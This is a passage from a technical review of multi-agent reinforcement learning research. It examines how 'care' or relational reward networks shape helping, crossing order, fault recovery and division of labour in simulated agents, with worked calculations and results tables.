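Both rules give the highest reward when all three agents have arrived, but they differ in how much reward agent 2 gives up to help. Under the sum, agent 2 loses 0.90 per step while it helps and gains 0.90 per step afterwards, so helping raises its total reward only if it takes less than half the remaining time. Under the product, agent 2 gives up nothing, because the relational reward is zero while agent 3 is outside a landmark.

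Suppose 40 steps remain and helping takes 25 of them. Ignoring discounting, the sum is 72 if agent 2 stays and 63 if it helps, while the product is 0 if it stays and 11 if it helps. Helping can therefore raise the product even when it lowers the group's total reward.

In the communitarian network, this product is closely related to *Nash social welfare*, a measure of fairness from economics. Nash social welfare is the geometric mean of everyone's rewards, which for three agents is the cube root of their product. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places it between two extremes, the total reward and the reward of the worst-off agent. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) uses it to discourage assignments that leave someone with very little, such as one that gives a driver no passengers.

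The choice of measure can change which learners look best. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares learners in Cleanup that train on the others' true rewards with learners that never observe them. The first kind produced the most in total but left its poorest agent at zero throughout, while the second raised the poorest agent's return to about 83.

Nash welfare usually applies to what each agent receives overall, but Haeri and colleagues multiply the agents' rewards at every step, which is stricter. If two agents take turns at a landmark, each earning 1 on alternate steps, both have earned 5 after ten steps, but the product of their rewards has been zero at every step. The product is positive only when both are at landmarks at the same time.

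This should also make the product harder to learn from. Suppose that, early in training, each of the three agents is near a landmark in one step out of ten, independently of the others. The sum is then above zero in 27 per cent of steps, and the product in 0.1 per cent. An agent training on the product would rarely receive any reward, which makes the reported advantage surprising and the missing comparison more important.

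Haeri and colleagues point out that, when rewards are positive, raising the reward of an agent with a positive weight always raises the relational reward under both rules. But rewards in their experiment are often exactly zero, and when one reward is zero, changing the others does not change the product.

Negative weights and negative rewards cause worse problems. The researchers propose negative weights to model hostility, but zero raised to a negative power is undefined. If an agent in Gao and Ventresca's version of Harvest valued its own reward and its target's equally, multiplying the shooter's loss of 1 by the target's loss of 50 would produce a gain of 50. Gao and Ventresca add rewards instead.

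The product's values also can't be used to compare one society with another, although the researchers treat average relational reward as a measure of social performance. Caring about more agents lowers an agent's score even when everybody does equally well. If all three agents sit at a distance of 0.1, an agent that values one reward scores 0.90, one that values two scores 0.82, and one that values three scores 0.74.

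### How much of the helping depends on the product

The sum and product rules give the same result in three of the six networks, the survivalist and the two collapsed ones. Every agent in these networks has a single weight of 1, so both rules give the one reward it values. Fast agents helped agent 3 in both collapsed networks, so helping doesn't require the product, and in these cases it can only come from the network.

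But these were also the easiest cases, because the helpers had no reward of their own to give up. In the communitarian, authoritarian and tribal networks, an agent has to weigh its own reward against another's, and the product may explain much of the result there.

In the authoritarian network, agent 1 trains on r₁ × r₃. The two rewards have equal weights, but agent 1 earns nothing at a landmark until agent 3 reaches one too. Consistent with this, the researchers observed agent 1 helping agent 3 before going to a landmark itself. If the rewards were added instead, agent 1 could earn its own reward from the start by staying at a landmark, and it might leave agent 2 to help agent 3.

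The communitarian result is open to the same doubt. Haeri and colleagues attribute the agents' similar individual rewards directly to their identical relational rewards. But the sum also gives all agents an identical relational reward, and it gives each of them 1.81 when one of the three earns nothing. Two other features of the experiment make equality more likely. The product falls to zero if any agent is left out, and there is a landmark for every agent.

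Retraining these three networks with the sum would show how much the product contributed. In later work from the same university, *Influence of Team Interactions on Multi-Robot Cooperation*, Findik, Osooli and colleagues (2023) used a weighted sum. But they combined all the rewards into one for the whole team and used a different task, so their results don't settle the question.

### Rank, need and the names of the networks

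Haeri and colleagues call agent 3 "the monarch" in the authoritarian network and "the dictator" in the collapsed version. It is also the slow agent, so it is the only one that needs help. When agents 1 and 2 push it to a landmark, an observer can't tell whether they are serving a superior or helping the weakest member of the group.

The names suggest more than the matrix contains. Agent 3 can't give orders or punish disobedience, and its slow body limits its influence over events. Agents 1 and 2 act in its interest because the designers trained them on its reward. The same matrix could represent two parents and a sick child, or two nurses and a patient. In a later application, the group did tie relations to need. *Advances in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Azadeh, 2024) describes a simulated team of four whose relational network changes after one member breaks down.

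A few more experiments would separate the effect of an agent's rank from the effect of its need for help. Which agent is slow matters only in the two authoritarian networks, because all agents occupy equivalent positions in the survivalist, communitarian and two tribal networks. Slowing agent 1 instead of agent 3 would show whether the fast agents neglect a slow one at the bottom of the hierarchy. Making all three agents equally fast would show what the subordinates do for a monarch that needs no help.

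The paper concludes that slow agents lower in the authoritarian hierarchy don't receive the assistance that slow agents higher up do, but its experiments didn't test this. Agent 3 was the slow agent in every experiment and stood at the top of both hierarchies. The prediction is reasonable, because no other agent's relational reward would depend on a slow agent at the bottom. The closest evidence is the survivalist network, where no other agent valued agent 3's reward and agent 3 did badly.

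"Tribal" is also a loose label. The researchers present the network's ties as family relations, but none of the ties is mutual. Agent 1 values agent 2's reward even though agent 2 doesn't value agent 1's. Members of families and tribes usually have obligations to each other. Haeri and colleagues acknowledge that tribal networks will be easier to picture with more agents, and a larger group could at least contain several tribes.

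The paper claims only that behaviour is "often analogous" to what people would intuitively expect of such societies. Even this is weak support for the labels, since the researchers chose both the names and the matrices before judging the resemblance. Someone who saw the videos without the names might not have recognised a monarchy. The matrix made agent 3's success valuable to the other agents, but nobody programmed them to push agent 3, and they discovered that method themselves.

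### The push that never came

In the collapsed tribal network, agent 1 trained only on agent 2's reward, while agent 2 stayed close to agent 3 instead of seeking its own landmark. Haeri and colleagues expected agent 1 to push agent 2 towards another landmark once agent 3 had reached one, but they did not observe this.

Their tentative explanation is that agent 1 couldn't learn to push agent 2 meaningfully because the two are equally fast. This fits the other results, because in every push they describe, the slow agent is the one being pushed.

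The training reward is another possible cause. Agent 1 earned nothing unless agent 2 came within 0.2 of a landmark, and agent 2 had no reason to go there or to stay. Agent 1 would therefore have had to push agent 2 most of the way before earning any reward. Giving agent 1 more speed would test the first explanation, and rewarding it for each small movement of agent 2 towards a landmark would test the second.

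All three agents could have done well without any such push. If agents 1 and 2 had each gone to a landmark, agent 1 would have gained from agent 2's reward and agent 3 from agent 1's. But neither fast agent put any weight on its own reward, so neither had a reason to go. Since no tie was mutual, no pair could solve the problem by exchanging favours either.

The matrix was enough to predict agent 2's behaviour but not agent 1's. A care network determines which outcomes an agent gains from, but whether the agent can bring them about depends on its speed, the other agents' behaviour and what it happens to discover in training.

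### Repeated runs and larger groups

The paper doesn't report how many training runs it used. Its 5,000 test episodes measure only policies that have already finished learning. If an agent's total reward had a standard deviation of 10 between episodes, averaging over 5,000 would give a standard error of about 0.14. That would be a precise estimate for one set of policies, but training again from a different seed might produce a set that behaves differently.

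Findik and colleagues averaged over 10 runs because, when a task has several equally good solutions, random exploration determines which one the agents reach. In the communitarian network, having agent 1 help and having agent 2 help are two such solutions. The failed forecast is also hard to interpret without repeated runs, as agent 1 might have learned to push agent 2 in some runs and not in others.

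Repeating the training was already normal when the experiment appeared. Lowe and colleagues had used 10 random seeds for tasks with a clear success or failure and 3 for the rest. But *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. It recommended 10 independent runs.

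Even ten runs may not be enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that 30 can be too few if a few runs turn out very differently from the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparisons based on five runs per game made a worthless change look like an improvement more than half the time.

The small group is another limitation by the researchers' own standard. Haeri and colleagues write that a theory of emergent behaviour needs many agents, complex interactions, and patterns visible only in the whole group, but one agent pushing another is visible in a pair. They present the work as a first step and name larger populations, changing networks and fractional weights as the next steps. A year later, Haeri's master's thesis (2023) on the same framework still used three agents.

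Gao and Ventresca add that the experiment covered only cooperative settings. The agents got in one another's way, but there was a landmark for each of them, so one agent's success never had to leave another worse off, as it often does in Harvest.

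## Using relations to weight a team's reward

In the six societies, each agent trained on its own relational reward. Researchers can also use the care weights to build a single reward for the whole team. In 2023, Findik and colleagues did this to control which of several good solutions a team learns. They started from a method called *value decomposition*.

### One team value, several agents

When a team receives a single reward, one learner could control all the agents, but the number of joint actions soon becomes too large. Separate learners avoid this but face the credit-assignment problem, which is harder when they can't see what their teammates did.

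Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed a compromise. Each agent has its own value function, and the team's value is their sum:

Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Q_n(o_n, a_n),

where o_i is what agent i has observed and a_i is its action.

During training, Q-learning corrects the sum of the agents' values. If two agents value their chosen actions at 2 and 3, the team's estimate is 5. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 7, the estimate was 2 too low, and the correction is passed back to both agents. A single step isn't enough to tell which agent was responsible for the difference. But over many steps, an agent's value can track only the part of the reward that varies with its own observations and actions.

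After training, each agent picks the action it values most, without computing the sum. These choices together maximise the sum because no agent's term depends on another's action. Five agents with eight actions each compare 40 values in total, instead of one for each of the 32,768 joint actions.

The method also helps with what Sunehag and colleagues call the lazy agent problem. When they trained one learner to control two agents, it often learned to use one and leave the other idle, because the second agent's early attempts had interfered with the first and lowered the team's reward.

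The agents' separate values don't measure who deserves credit, because adding 10 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 10 from all of another's leaves the sum and every choice unchanged. Even formulas designed to assign credit can give different results. In a warehouse example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), one agent's credit is 10 pallets if it is defined as what the team would lose without that agent, but 6.67 if it is defined as the amount the agent adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined.

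A sum also can't represent a benefit that depends on a combination of actions. In a two-step game from *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agent A first chooses between a safe state, where the team gets 7 whatever it does, and a risky state with these rewards:

| | B's first action | B's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **A's first action** | 0 | 1 |
| **A's second action** | 1 | 8 |

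The best plan is to take the risk and earn 8. But if the agents try all four combinations equally often, the closest-fitting sum gives the best one a value of only 6.5, so agent A chooses the safe option.

QMIX, a later method also covered in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when an agent's own value rises. It can represent more kinds of team value, and each agent can still choose its action alone. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a case that neither a sum nor QMIX can represent. Two agents each decide whether to repair a component in a system with a spare. If one repair is enough, repairing is worthwhile only when the other agent does nothing.

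### Only the column totals count

Plain value decomposition trains on the sum of the agents' individual rewards, all with the same weight. Findik and colleagues used the care weights instead:

r_team = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij r_j

Collecting the terms that belong to each reward gives

r_team = Σ_j c_j r_j, where c_j = Σ_i w_ij.

Here c_j is the sum of column j in the care matrix, which is the total weight that all agents, including j, put on agent j's reward. The network affects training only through these sums, so its n² weights reduce to n numbers, one for the importance of each agent.

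In the researchers' example, two agents each give their own reward a weight of 1, and agent 1 also gives agent 2's reward a weight of 0.5. The team reward is r₁ + 1.5r₂. If agent 1 instead values only agent 2's reward, at 1, while agent 2 values agent 1's reward at 1 and its own at 0.5, the team reward is the same. Started from the same seed, the two networks would produce identical training runs, although they describe very different relationships.

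The six societies of Haeri and colleagues lose most of their differences in the same way:

| Network | Column totals for agents 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| **Survivalist** | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Communitarian** | 3, 3, 3 |
| **Tribal** | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Collapsed tribal** | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Authoritarian** | 1, 1, 3 |
| **Collapsed authoritarian** | 0, 0, 3 |

Multiplying all the totals by the same number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the team has the same task under the first four networks. Under the survivalist network, in which every agent values only itself, the agents form an ordinary cooperative team. Findik and colleagues note this equivalence for self-interested networks, but they don't note that it holds for any network with equal column totals.

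When each agent has its own relational reward, the rows matter as well as the totals. In the earlier game, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. With separate rewards, the two networks that share totals of 1 and 1.5 lead to different behaviour. Under the first, agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, for individual rewards of −1 and 5. Under the second, both cooperate and get 4 each. With a team reward, both networks lead to mutual cooperation, which scores 4 + 1.5 × 4 = 10, while the next best outcome scores 6.5.

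A weighted team reward sets whose success counts most, but all the agents maximise the same number, so none can gain by defecting. This removes the social dilemma, so the method can't be used to study exploitation or one-sided care. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for games that mix cooperation and competition, keeps the agents' rewards separate. Experimenters can switch between private, relational and team-average rewards without changing the game's payoffs, so they can separate the effect of a relation from the effect of sharing one goal.

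The method is also easier to use than its inventors suggest, because a designer needs to choose only the column totals. For twenty agents, that means choosing 20 totals instead of 400 weights. Findik and colleagues warn that adjusting the weights becomes tedious and eventually impractical as a team grows.

### Who crosses the bridge first

Findik and colleagues tested the method on Switch, a game with two areas joined by a bridge that only one agent can cross at a time. Each agent earns 5 for reaching its goal on the far side and loses 0.1 for every step it spends away from the goal. One red and one blue agent start on opposite sides, so one has to wait for the other. The table gives their average individual rewards over ten runs.

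| Relation | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| **None (plain value decomposition)** | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| **Red also values blue's reward** | 3.80 | 4.40 |
| **Blue also values red's reward** | 4.39 | 3.86 |

The averages in the first row are nearly equal, but the two agents earned unequal rewards in every run. Crossing first earns 4.40 and crossing second earns 3.80, so an average of 4.10 means that red went first in about half the runs. Chance during early exploration determined the order. When red valued blue's reward, blue always went first, and when blue valued red's reward, red always went first.

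In principle, any positive weight is enough to break the tie between the two equally good solutions. If red gives blue's reward a weight of w, the team reward is 8.2 + 4.4w when blue goes first and 8.2 + 3.8w when red does. The relation therefore favours blue going first, without lowering the unweighted team reward. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, getting agents to choose the same optimum is the main difficulty that remains once they share a reward.

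A relation can also make the team accept a slower crossing order that it would otherwise avoid. In the three-agent version, red and green start on the left and blue on the right, so the quickest solution is for red and green to cross one after the other before blue.

| Network's effect | Red | Green | Blue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No relations: red or green first, blue last** | 4.38 | 4.35 | 3.66 | 12.39 |
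| **Red, green, blue** | 4.40 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 12.40 |
| **Blue first, then red or green** | 3.75 | 3.76 | 4.40 | 11.91 |
| **Green, blue, red** | 3.13 | 4.40 | 3.78 | 11.31 |

The second network sets the order of red and green without any loss of reward. Putting blue first raises blue's reward by 0.70 but lowers the other two agents' combined reward by 1.19, so it raises the team reward only if blue's column total is at least 1.7 times theirs.

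The last order lowers the summed reward the most, from about 12.4 to 11.3, because the agents spend 11 extra steps away from the goals. The agents were never trained on this unweighted sum, though Findik and colleagues present the drop as evidence that agents put relationships ahead of collective reward. Even under the weighted sum, blue's reward would have to count about fifteen times as much as red's for this order to beat green, red, blue, since blue gains only 0.08 and red loses 1.17. A mild preference for blue wouldn't produce this order unless training had stopped short of the best solution.

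In the runs with four agents, two started on each side, and all four valued yellow's reward. The researchers expected yellow to cross first and blue, which started on the same side, to follow. Yellow did well, but blue came second in only 8 of the 10 runs. In the other two, any of the remaining three could follow. The prediction about blue came from the layout of the game, since the column totals gave blue, red and green equal weight.

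The researchers then trained all four agents for 1,000 episodes, froze yellow's neural network, and trained the other three for another 9,000. With yellow no longer learning, the others had a more stable environment. Blue now followed reliably, and the summed reward rose from 14.9 to 15.6.

Four small wheeled robots also carried out the trained behaviour in a laboratory copy of the game. The demonstration shows that the learned commands work on real machines, although the learning took place in simulation.

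### Helping a team find the best solution

In the two-agent bridge game, the team could find both solutions without help. The same researchers also tried tasks in which plain value decomposition often failed to find the best solution. Two agents moved around a five-by-five grid and could push each other one square at a time. They earned 10 for consuming a resource and lost 1 per step for each unconsumed resource, except while standing on a resource's location.

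In one task, each agent had a resource that only it could consume, and the red agent could move only up and down. The blue agent had to push red towards red's resource before going to its own. After 40,000 episodes, agents trained with plain value decomposition had found this solution in 2 of 10 runs. When the network gave red's reward extra weight, the agents found it in 8 of 10. If the extra weight made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2 per cent of such experiments.

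Helping red was already the best plan for the unweighted team, so the relation probably helped by making that plan easier to discover. Blue has to learn to push while also learning the simpler task of collecting its own resource, and a larger weight on red's reward strengthens the signal blue gets after a successful push.

In a second task, blue's battery lasted five moves and red's lasted ten. The best plan was for red to leave the near resource to blue and walk to the far one. With plain value decomposition, red learned to leave the near resource but not to fetch the far one. Red averaged 2.0 and blue 0.3. With extra weight on blue's reward, the agents followed the full plan, and red averaged 5.0 and blue 7.9.

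The same kind of network can lower a team's total reward. When there was only one resource and it lay closer to red, an equally weighted team let red take it, and red received 9 and blue −2. With extra weight on blue's reward, red left the resource for blue, and red received −4.2 and blue 7. The total fell from 7 to 2.8.

With these figures, weights of 1 and 1.5 are only just enough to produce the sacrifice. The team reward is 6.3 if blue takes the resource and 6 if red does. Lowering the 1.5 to 1.4 changes these rewards to 5.6 and 6.2, so red should take the resource. The best behaviour switches at a weight of about 1.47, so a designer who moved the weight from 1.1 to 1.4, or from 1.5 to 3, should see no change.

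These experiments compared the relational method only with plain value decomposition, so they don't show whether QMIX, or more exploration, would have found the same solutions without a relation.

### Recovering from a malfunction

If a relation can direct a team towards one solution, changing the relation might help the team find another when circumstances change. The group tested this in 2024 by disabling an agent partway through training.

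Findik, Hasenfus and Azadeh, in *Collaborative Adaptation for Recovery from Unforeseen Malfunctions*, used a grid with four agents and immobilised the green one after 5,000 episodes. They then increased exploration for every method, and in the relational version they made all agents prioritise green's reward. Red learned to push green down one square, and orange learned to push it right, onto the nearest resource. The table gives the agents' summed reward, averaged over ten runs.

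| Method | Before the failure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learners** | 24.0 | −1.0 |
| **Plain value decomposition** | 22.2 | −240.0 |
| **With relations** | 22.2 | 37.0 |

Agents trained with plain value decomposition learned to help green in 40 per cent of runs. In the rest, they got stuck pushing one another or consumed resources without helping green, and the penalties mounted. The independent learners sometimes pushed green too, but the researchers saw no sign that the help was deliberate.

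The score of 37 is strange because a team with a broken member earned more than any intact team had. Under the researchers' listed reward rules, losing a mobile agent shouldn't increase the reward. They also mention a reward for pushing that isn't on the list, which may account for the increase. All three methods faced the same rules, so the gap between them is still evidence for using relations, but 37 doesn't measure how much of its former performance the team recovered.

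The second test used a simulated four-legged robot, with one agent controlling each leg. The agents received a common reward for moving forward, so there were no individual rewards to weight. Findik, Robinette and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Q-Functionals*, put the weights on the agents' values instead:

Q_team = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij Q_j = Σ_j c_j Q_j

Again only the column totals matter, but here the weights don't change the reward. If a leg's value counts double, its network can learn values half as large and still choose the same actions. Positive totals therefore leave the team's goal unchanged and affect only how strongly training adjusts each leg. A total of zero removes a leg from the calculation.

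After 30,000 episodes, the researchers disabled one leg and reduced its importance. After another 30,000, the relational agents averaged a reward of 733 and the independent learners 381, though the 381 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of ±218 over three runs. In the later malfunction paper, Findik and colleagues repeated the test and added MADDPG. The relational agents reached 768, the independent learners 370 and MADDPG 340.

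Neither experiment included the same value-based method with equal weights, so the advantage may come from learning a joint value rather than from the relations. In the first experiment, the relational agents were already ahead before the leg failed, by 664 to 566. *Coordinated Q-Functionals* (Findik and Azadeh, 2025) later tested a version with a plain sum and no relational network. In a task where four agents each controlled one leg of two walking robots carrying a package, this version scored 91, compared with 31 for independent learners. Joint training can evidently produce a large advantage in learning to walk without any relations.

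The grid and the robot also needed opposite changes. In the grid, the team had to help its broken member, so the researchers raised green's importance. In the robot, the other legs had to manage without the broken one, so the researchers lowered its importance. In both cases they assumed a detector that reports which agent has failed and when. The researchers had already chosen whether the team should help the failed agent or work around it, and the network helped the agents carry out that choice.

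### Other ways to steer a team

More recent methods address parts of the same problem without specifying which agents value which others. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) prepares agents for failures during training. An additional learner, the "Switcher", chooses which agent malfunctions and when, to disrupt the team as much as possible, and the other agents learn to cope. This avoids redesigning a network after each failure, but the team has to train on failures that may never happen.

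Like the bridge experiments, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to bring a team with a common reward to a particular desired outcome. It uses a targeted intervention instead of a coordinator for the whole team. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) keeps the agents' local rewards and combines them using a graph of which agents depend on one another. Unlike a care network, which expresses what the designer wants, such a graph describes how the environment works.

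A designer may also have to decide how to divide the burden of a limit that applies to everyone. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) gives an example in which agents must keep their combined actions within a shared budget. Every way of dividing the responsibility uses the same amount of the budget, but the agents' total welfare differs. An equal division is best exactly when all agents' welfare counts equally.

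## Network position in shared-resource dilemmas

In Harvest and Cleanup, unlike in the bridge game, each agent trains on its own reward, so it still has an incentive to act selfishly. In April 2026, Gao and Ventresca published the largest test so far of care networks in these two games, with populations of 5, 7, 9 and 20 agents. They wanted to know whether agents in similar network positions would learn similar behaviour.

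### Three rules for whom to value

They call their method *socio-relational intrinsic motivation*. Each agent i trains on

r_i + α Σ r_j + β Σ r_k + ω Σ r_m,

where every r is an individual reward. The agents j are i's direct neighbours. The agents k are the neighbours that form a triangle with i, meaning a clique of three. The agents m lie on a shortest path from i to the agent with the highest betweenness, and they include that central agent itself. In the main experiments, one of the weights α, β and ω was 1 and the other two were 0, so an agent valued another's reward either fully or not at all.

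On a star of five agents, the three preferences work out as follows.

| Preference | The hub values | Each outer agent values |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct neighbours** | Itself and all four others | Itself and the hub |
| **Triangles** | Only itself | Only itself |
| **Central agent** | Only itself | Itself and the hub |

A star has no triangles, so the triangle preference leaves five selfish agents. The central-agent preference creates a larger version of Haeri and colleagues' authoritarian network.

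Because these are care networks, any agent can still meet or fire at any other, and an agent's position in the network gives it no territory or information that the others lack.

Gao and Ventresca first ran five trials of each combination of network and preference to see when behaviour settled, then did five full training runs of 100 million steps. Groups of seven and nine used the same map as groups of five, so they had fewer apples per agent. For the group of 20, the researchers enlarged the map to keep the supply per agent constant.

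### The Bridging Capacity Index

To track who ended up with the reward, Gao and Ventresca devised the *Bridging Capacity Index* (BCI). It builds on the work of the sociologist Ronald Burt. When two groups have no tie between them, someone who knows both can profit by carrying information across the gap, which Burt called a structural hole. *Burt's constraint* measures how far a person lacks such opportunities. According to *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), a survey of network measures, it is high when a person's contacts communicate heavily with one another or share information through a central contact. For agent i, the constraint is

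C_i = Σ_j ( p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj )²,

where p_ij is the share of i's ties that go to neighbour j, and q runs over i's other neighbours. An agent's bridging capacity is 1 − C_i. The index averages these capacities, weighting each by the individual reward R_i that the agent collected over an episode:

BCI = Σ_i (1 − C_i) R_i / Σ_i R_i

In the star network, the hub has four neighbours, each accounting for a quarter of its ties, and the neighbours have no ties to each other. The hub's constraint is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, so its bridging capacity is 0.75. Each outer agent has a single tie, so its constraint is 1 and its capacity is 0. Since only the hub contributes to the index, the index equals 0.75 times the hub's share of all reward. Dividing the published 95 per cent confidence intervals by 0.75 therefore gives the intervals for that share.

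| Preference | BCI in Harvest | Hub's share | BCI in Cleanup | Hub's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct neighbours** | 0.015–0.035 | 2–5% | 0 | 0% |
| **Triangles** | 0.141–0.159 | 19–21% | 0.068–0.306 | 9–41% |
| **Central agent** | 0.263–0.311 | 35–42% | 0.338–0.651 | 45–87% |

The hub's share in Harvest is about 3 per cent when agents value their neighbours. Under the triangle preference it is about 20 per cent, the even split expected from five selfish agents. It is roughly double that when the outer agents value the hub and the hub values only itself. The hub doesn't take everything, because an outer agent gains as much from eating an apple as from leaving it to the hub.

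The index is harder to interpret on other networks. In a complete network, where every agent is tied to every other, each agent's bridging capacity is 0.234, so the index is 0.234 even if one agent takes all the apples.

In the wheel, a hub has ties to four agents that also form a ring. Because these four have ties to one another, the hub's bridging capacity is 0.306, lower than the 0.344 of the agents on the rim. A high index in the wheel therefore means that the hub earned little, as a low index does in the star. Gao and Ventresca read the wheel's high index as a sign that agents in bridging positions collected much of the reward, and by their own measure those agents are the four on the rim.

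The "House" network, a square with a triangle on top, has a similar problem. The two agents where the roof meets the walls have the most ties and the highest betweenness, but their bridging capacity is 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the two agents at the bottom. If reward moves from the bottom agents to the central ones, the index falls slightly. This may be why the index didn't differ significantly in Harvest between agents that valued their neighbours and agents that valued the central position.

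The mismatch comes from Burt's theory, in which a broker profits from what passes through it. Nothing passes between these agents, so bridging a gap gives an agent no advantage. The index works on the star network because it reduces to one agent's share of the reward, which the researchers could have reported directly.

### Who cleans and who harvests

In Cleanup, Gao and Ventresca scored each agent by dividing its cleaning actions by the sum of its cleaning actions and the apples it collected. A pure cleaner scores 1 and a pure harvester scores 0.

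When agents valued their neighbours, the star's hub scored 1 in all five runs. The best-connected agents in the networks of nine and seven agents averaged 0.992 and 0.998, respectively. In the House, which has two best-connected agents, at least one of them cleaned full-time in every run, while the other either also cleaned or only harvested.

When agents valued fellow members of a triangle, each clique divided into cleaners, with average scores between 0.983 and 0.999, and harvesters, with averages between 0.007 and 0.166. Agents outside the cliques did no cleaning and ate the apples that the cleaning produced. When agents valued the central position, the agent with the highest betweenness almost stopped cleaning. Its average score was between 0.007 and 0.032, depending on the network, and the other agents took over the cleaning in no fixed pattern.

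A small calculation explains most of these roles. Suppose nobody cleans at first, and if one agent starts cleaning, each of the other four can pick five apples. The table shows the cleaning agent's relational reward.

| Network and preference | Agent that cleans | Its relational reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Star, direct neighbours** | Hub | 20 |
| **Star, direct neighbours** | Outer agent | 5 |
| **Star, central agent** | Hub | 0 |
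| **Star, central agent** | Outer agent | 5 |
| **House, triangles** | Clique member | 10 |
| **House, triangles** | Outsider | 0 |

The hub has by far the strongest incentive to clean when it values everybody, and none when it values only itself. A clique member benefits when its two fellow members get apples, but half of the apples go to outsiders. The researchers trained each outsider only on its own reward, so calling it a free-rider adds little.

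All three clique members value one another equally, so the matrix doesn't determine which of them cleans, and the cleaner did vary between runs. A division of labour isn't in itself evidence of the network's influence, because steady cleaners also emerged without any network in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues and by Willis and colleagues. A care network can add some control over who cleans, though the agents still had to discover the roles for themselves.

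On the star with triangle preference, where all five agents are selfish, the average score was 0.67, but these agents may have cleaned very little. Agents without a network earned only about 3 each in Cleanup, and an agent that picks three apples scores 0.67 if it performs six cleaning actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. A middling score can thus come from agents that do almost nothing useful. Scores near 0 and 1 are more informative, provided that the agents did a substantial amount of cleaning or harvesting.

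### Position or amount of care

In the star network, the hub learns to maximise a relational reward that is the sum of all five individual rewards, so an apple counts the same for the hub whichever agent eats it. The hub therefore loses none of this reward by leaving apples to others, although Gao and Ventresca describe the best-connected agents as acting out of "pure prosocial behavior" and sacrificing their own benefit.

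This follows from the decision to give every tie a weight of 1. An agent with four neighbours puts a total weight of 4 on other agents' rewards, while an agent with one neighbour puts a total weight of 1. Hughes and colleagues avoided this in their model of inequity aversion by dividing each agent's comparisons by N − 1, the number of other agents. Without such a correction, agents with more ties also put more total weight on others' rewards, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

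The threshold that Willis and colleagues measured in Harvest, a care weight of about 0.4 on every other agent, gives a rough sense of how much this matters. If restraint becomes worthwhile at that weight, it must bring the others combined about 1/0.4 = 2.5 times what the agent gives up. Suppose this benefit is spread evenly over four others. The star's hub values all of them and counts the full 2.5, well above the 1 it gives up. An outer agent values only the hub and counts a quarter of the benefit, or 0.625, so it should keep harvesting. The calculation is rough because Willis and colleagues used groups of seven agents rather than five, but it matches what happened in the star.

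If each agent's weights were divided by its number of neighbours, the hub would value each outer agent at 1/4 and count 0.625 of the benefit, the same as an outer agent does. By this measure, it would have no more reason to hold back than any other agent. Repeating the experiment with these weights would show whether position matters when every agent gives its neighbours the same total weight.

Existing results suggest the amount of care. In four of the five-agent networks, the agents fall into only two groups by bridging capacity, so one can convert the published median of the index into the share of reward that the best-connected agents received. In the bipartite network, two agents each have ties to the same three others. The "symmetric" network adds a tie between those two.

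| Network | Ties of best-connected / other agents | Their share if equal | In Harvest | In Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Star** | 4 / 1 | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| **Symmetric** | 4 / 2 | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| **Bipartite** | 3 / 2 | 40% | 15% | 1% |
| **Wheel** | 4 / 3 | 20% | 13% | 3% |

In Harvest, the best-connected agents come closer to an equal share as the ratio of their ties to the others' ties falls. The star's hub gets about a seventh of an equal share and the wheel's hub about two thirds. The pattern is also unreliable between runs in the wheel, whose hub earns the least in three of the five runs and ranks second from last or in the middle in the other two. Gao and Ventresca give much the same explanation for this exception, which is that when every agent cares about most of the others, their relational rewards overlap and network structure makes less difference.

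### What the group earns

Populations also differ in their total amount of care, which makes their rewards harder to compare. In the House version of Harvest, the 95 per cent interval for the group's reward was 104–120 when agents valued their neighbours, 76–86 when they valued the central position, and 62–68 when they valued members of their triangle. Valuing neighbours creates 12 one-way care ties in this network, while valuing triangle members creates only 6. The complete network has 20, and its populations averaged 138. More care went with more reward, so the low total for the triangle preference may have nothing to do with cliques.

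In the network of 20 agents, the central-agent preference did best instead, at 64–73, against 55–62 for neighbours and 47–48 for triangles. So no single preference is best for every group. Gao and Ventresca also let an algorithm adjust all three weights during training in the House, and the group's reward rose to about 151. That is more than the complete network achieved, but in a mixture a neighbour counts once for each category it belongs to, and the algorithm could also change the total amount of care.

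How any of these populations compares with agents that have no network is less clear. In a discussion of individual rewards, Gao and Ventresca report that their baseline agents had a mean reward of 48 in Harvest. If each of the five agents earned 48, the group earned about 242, more than the networked populations. If 48 was the group's total, it earned less than any population in the House. Whether the care networks helped or harmed the groups in Harvest depends on which reading is correct. The researchers say they aimed to study behaviour, not to resolve the dilemma, but a claim that some agents protect the shared resource depends on such comparisons.

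### Which agents fire in Harvest

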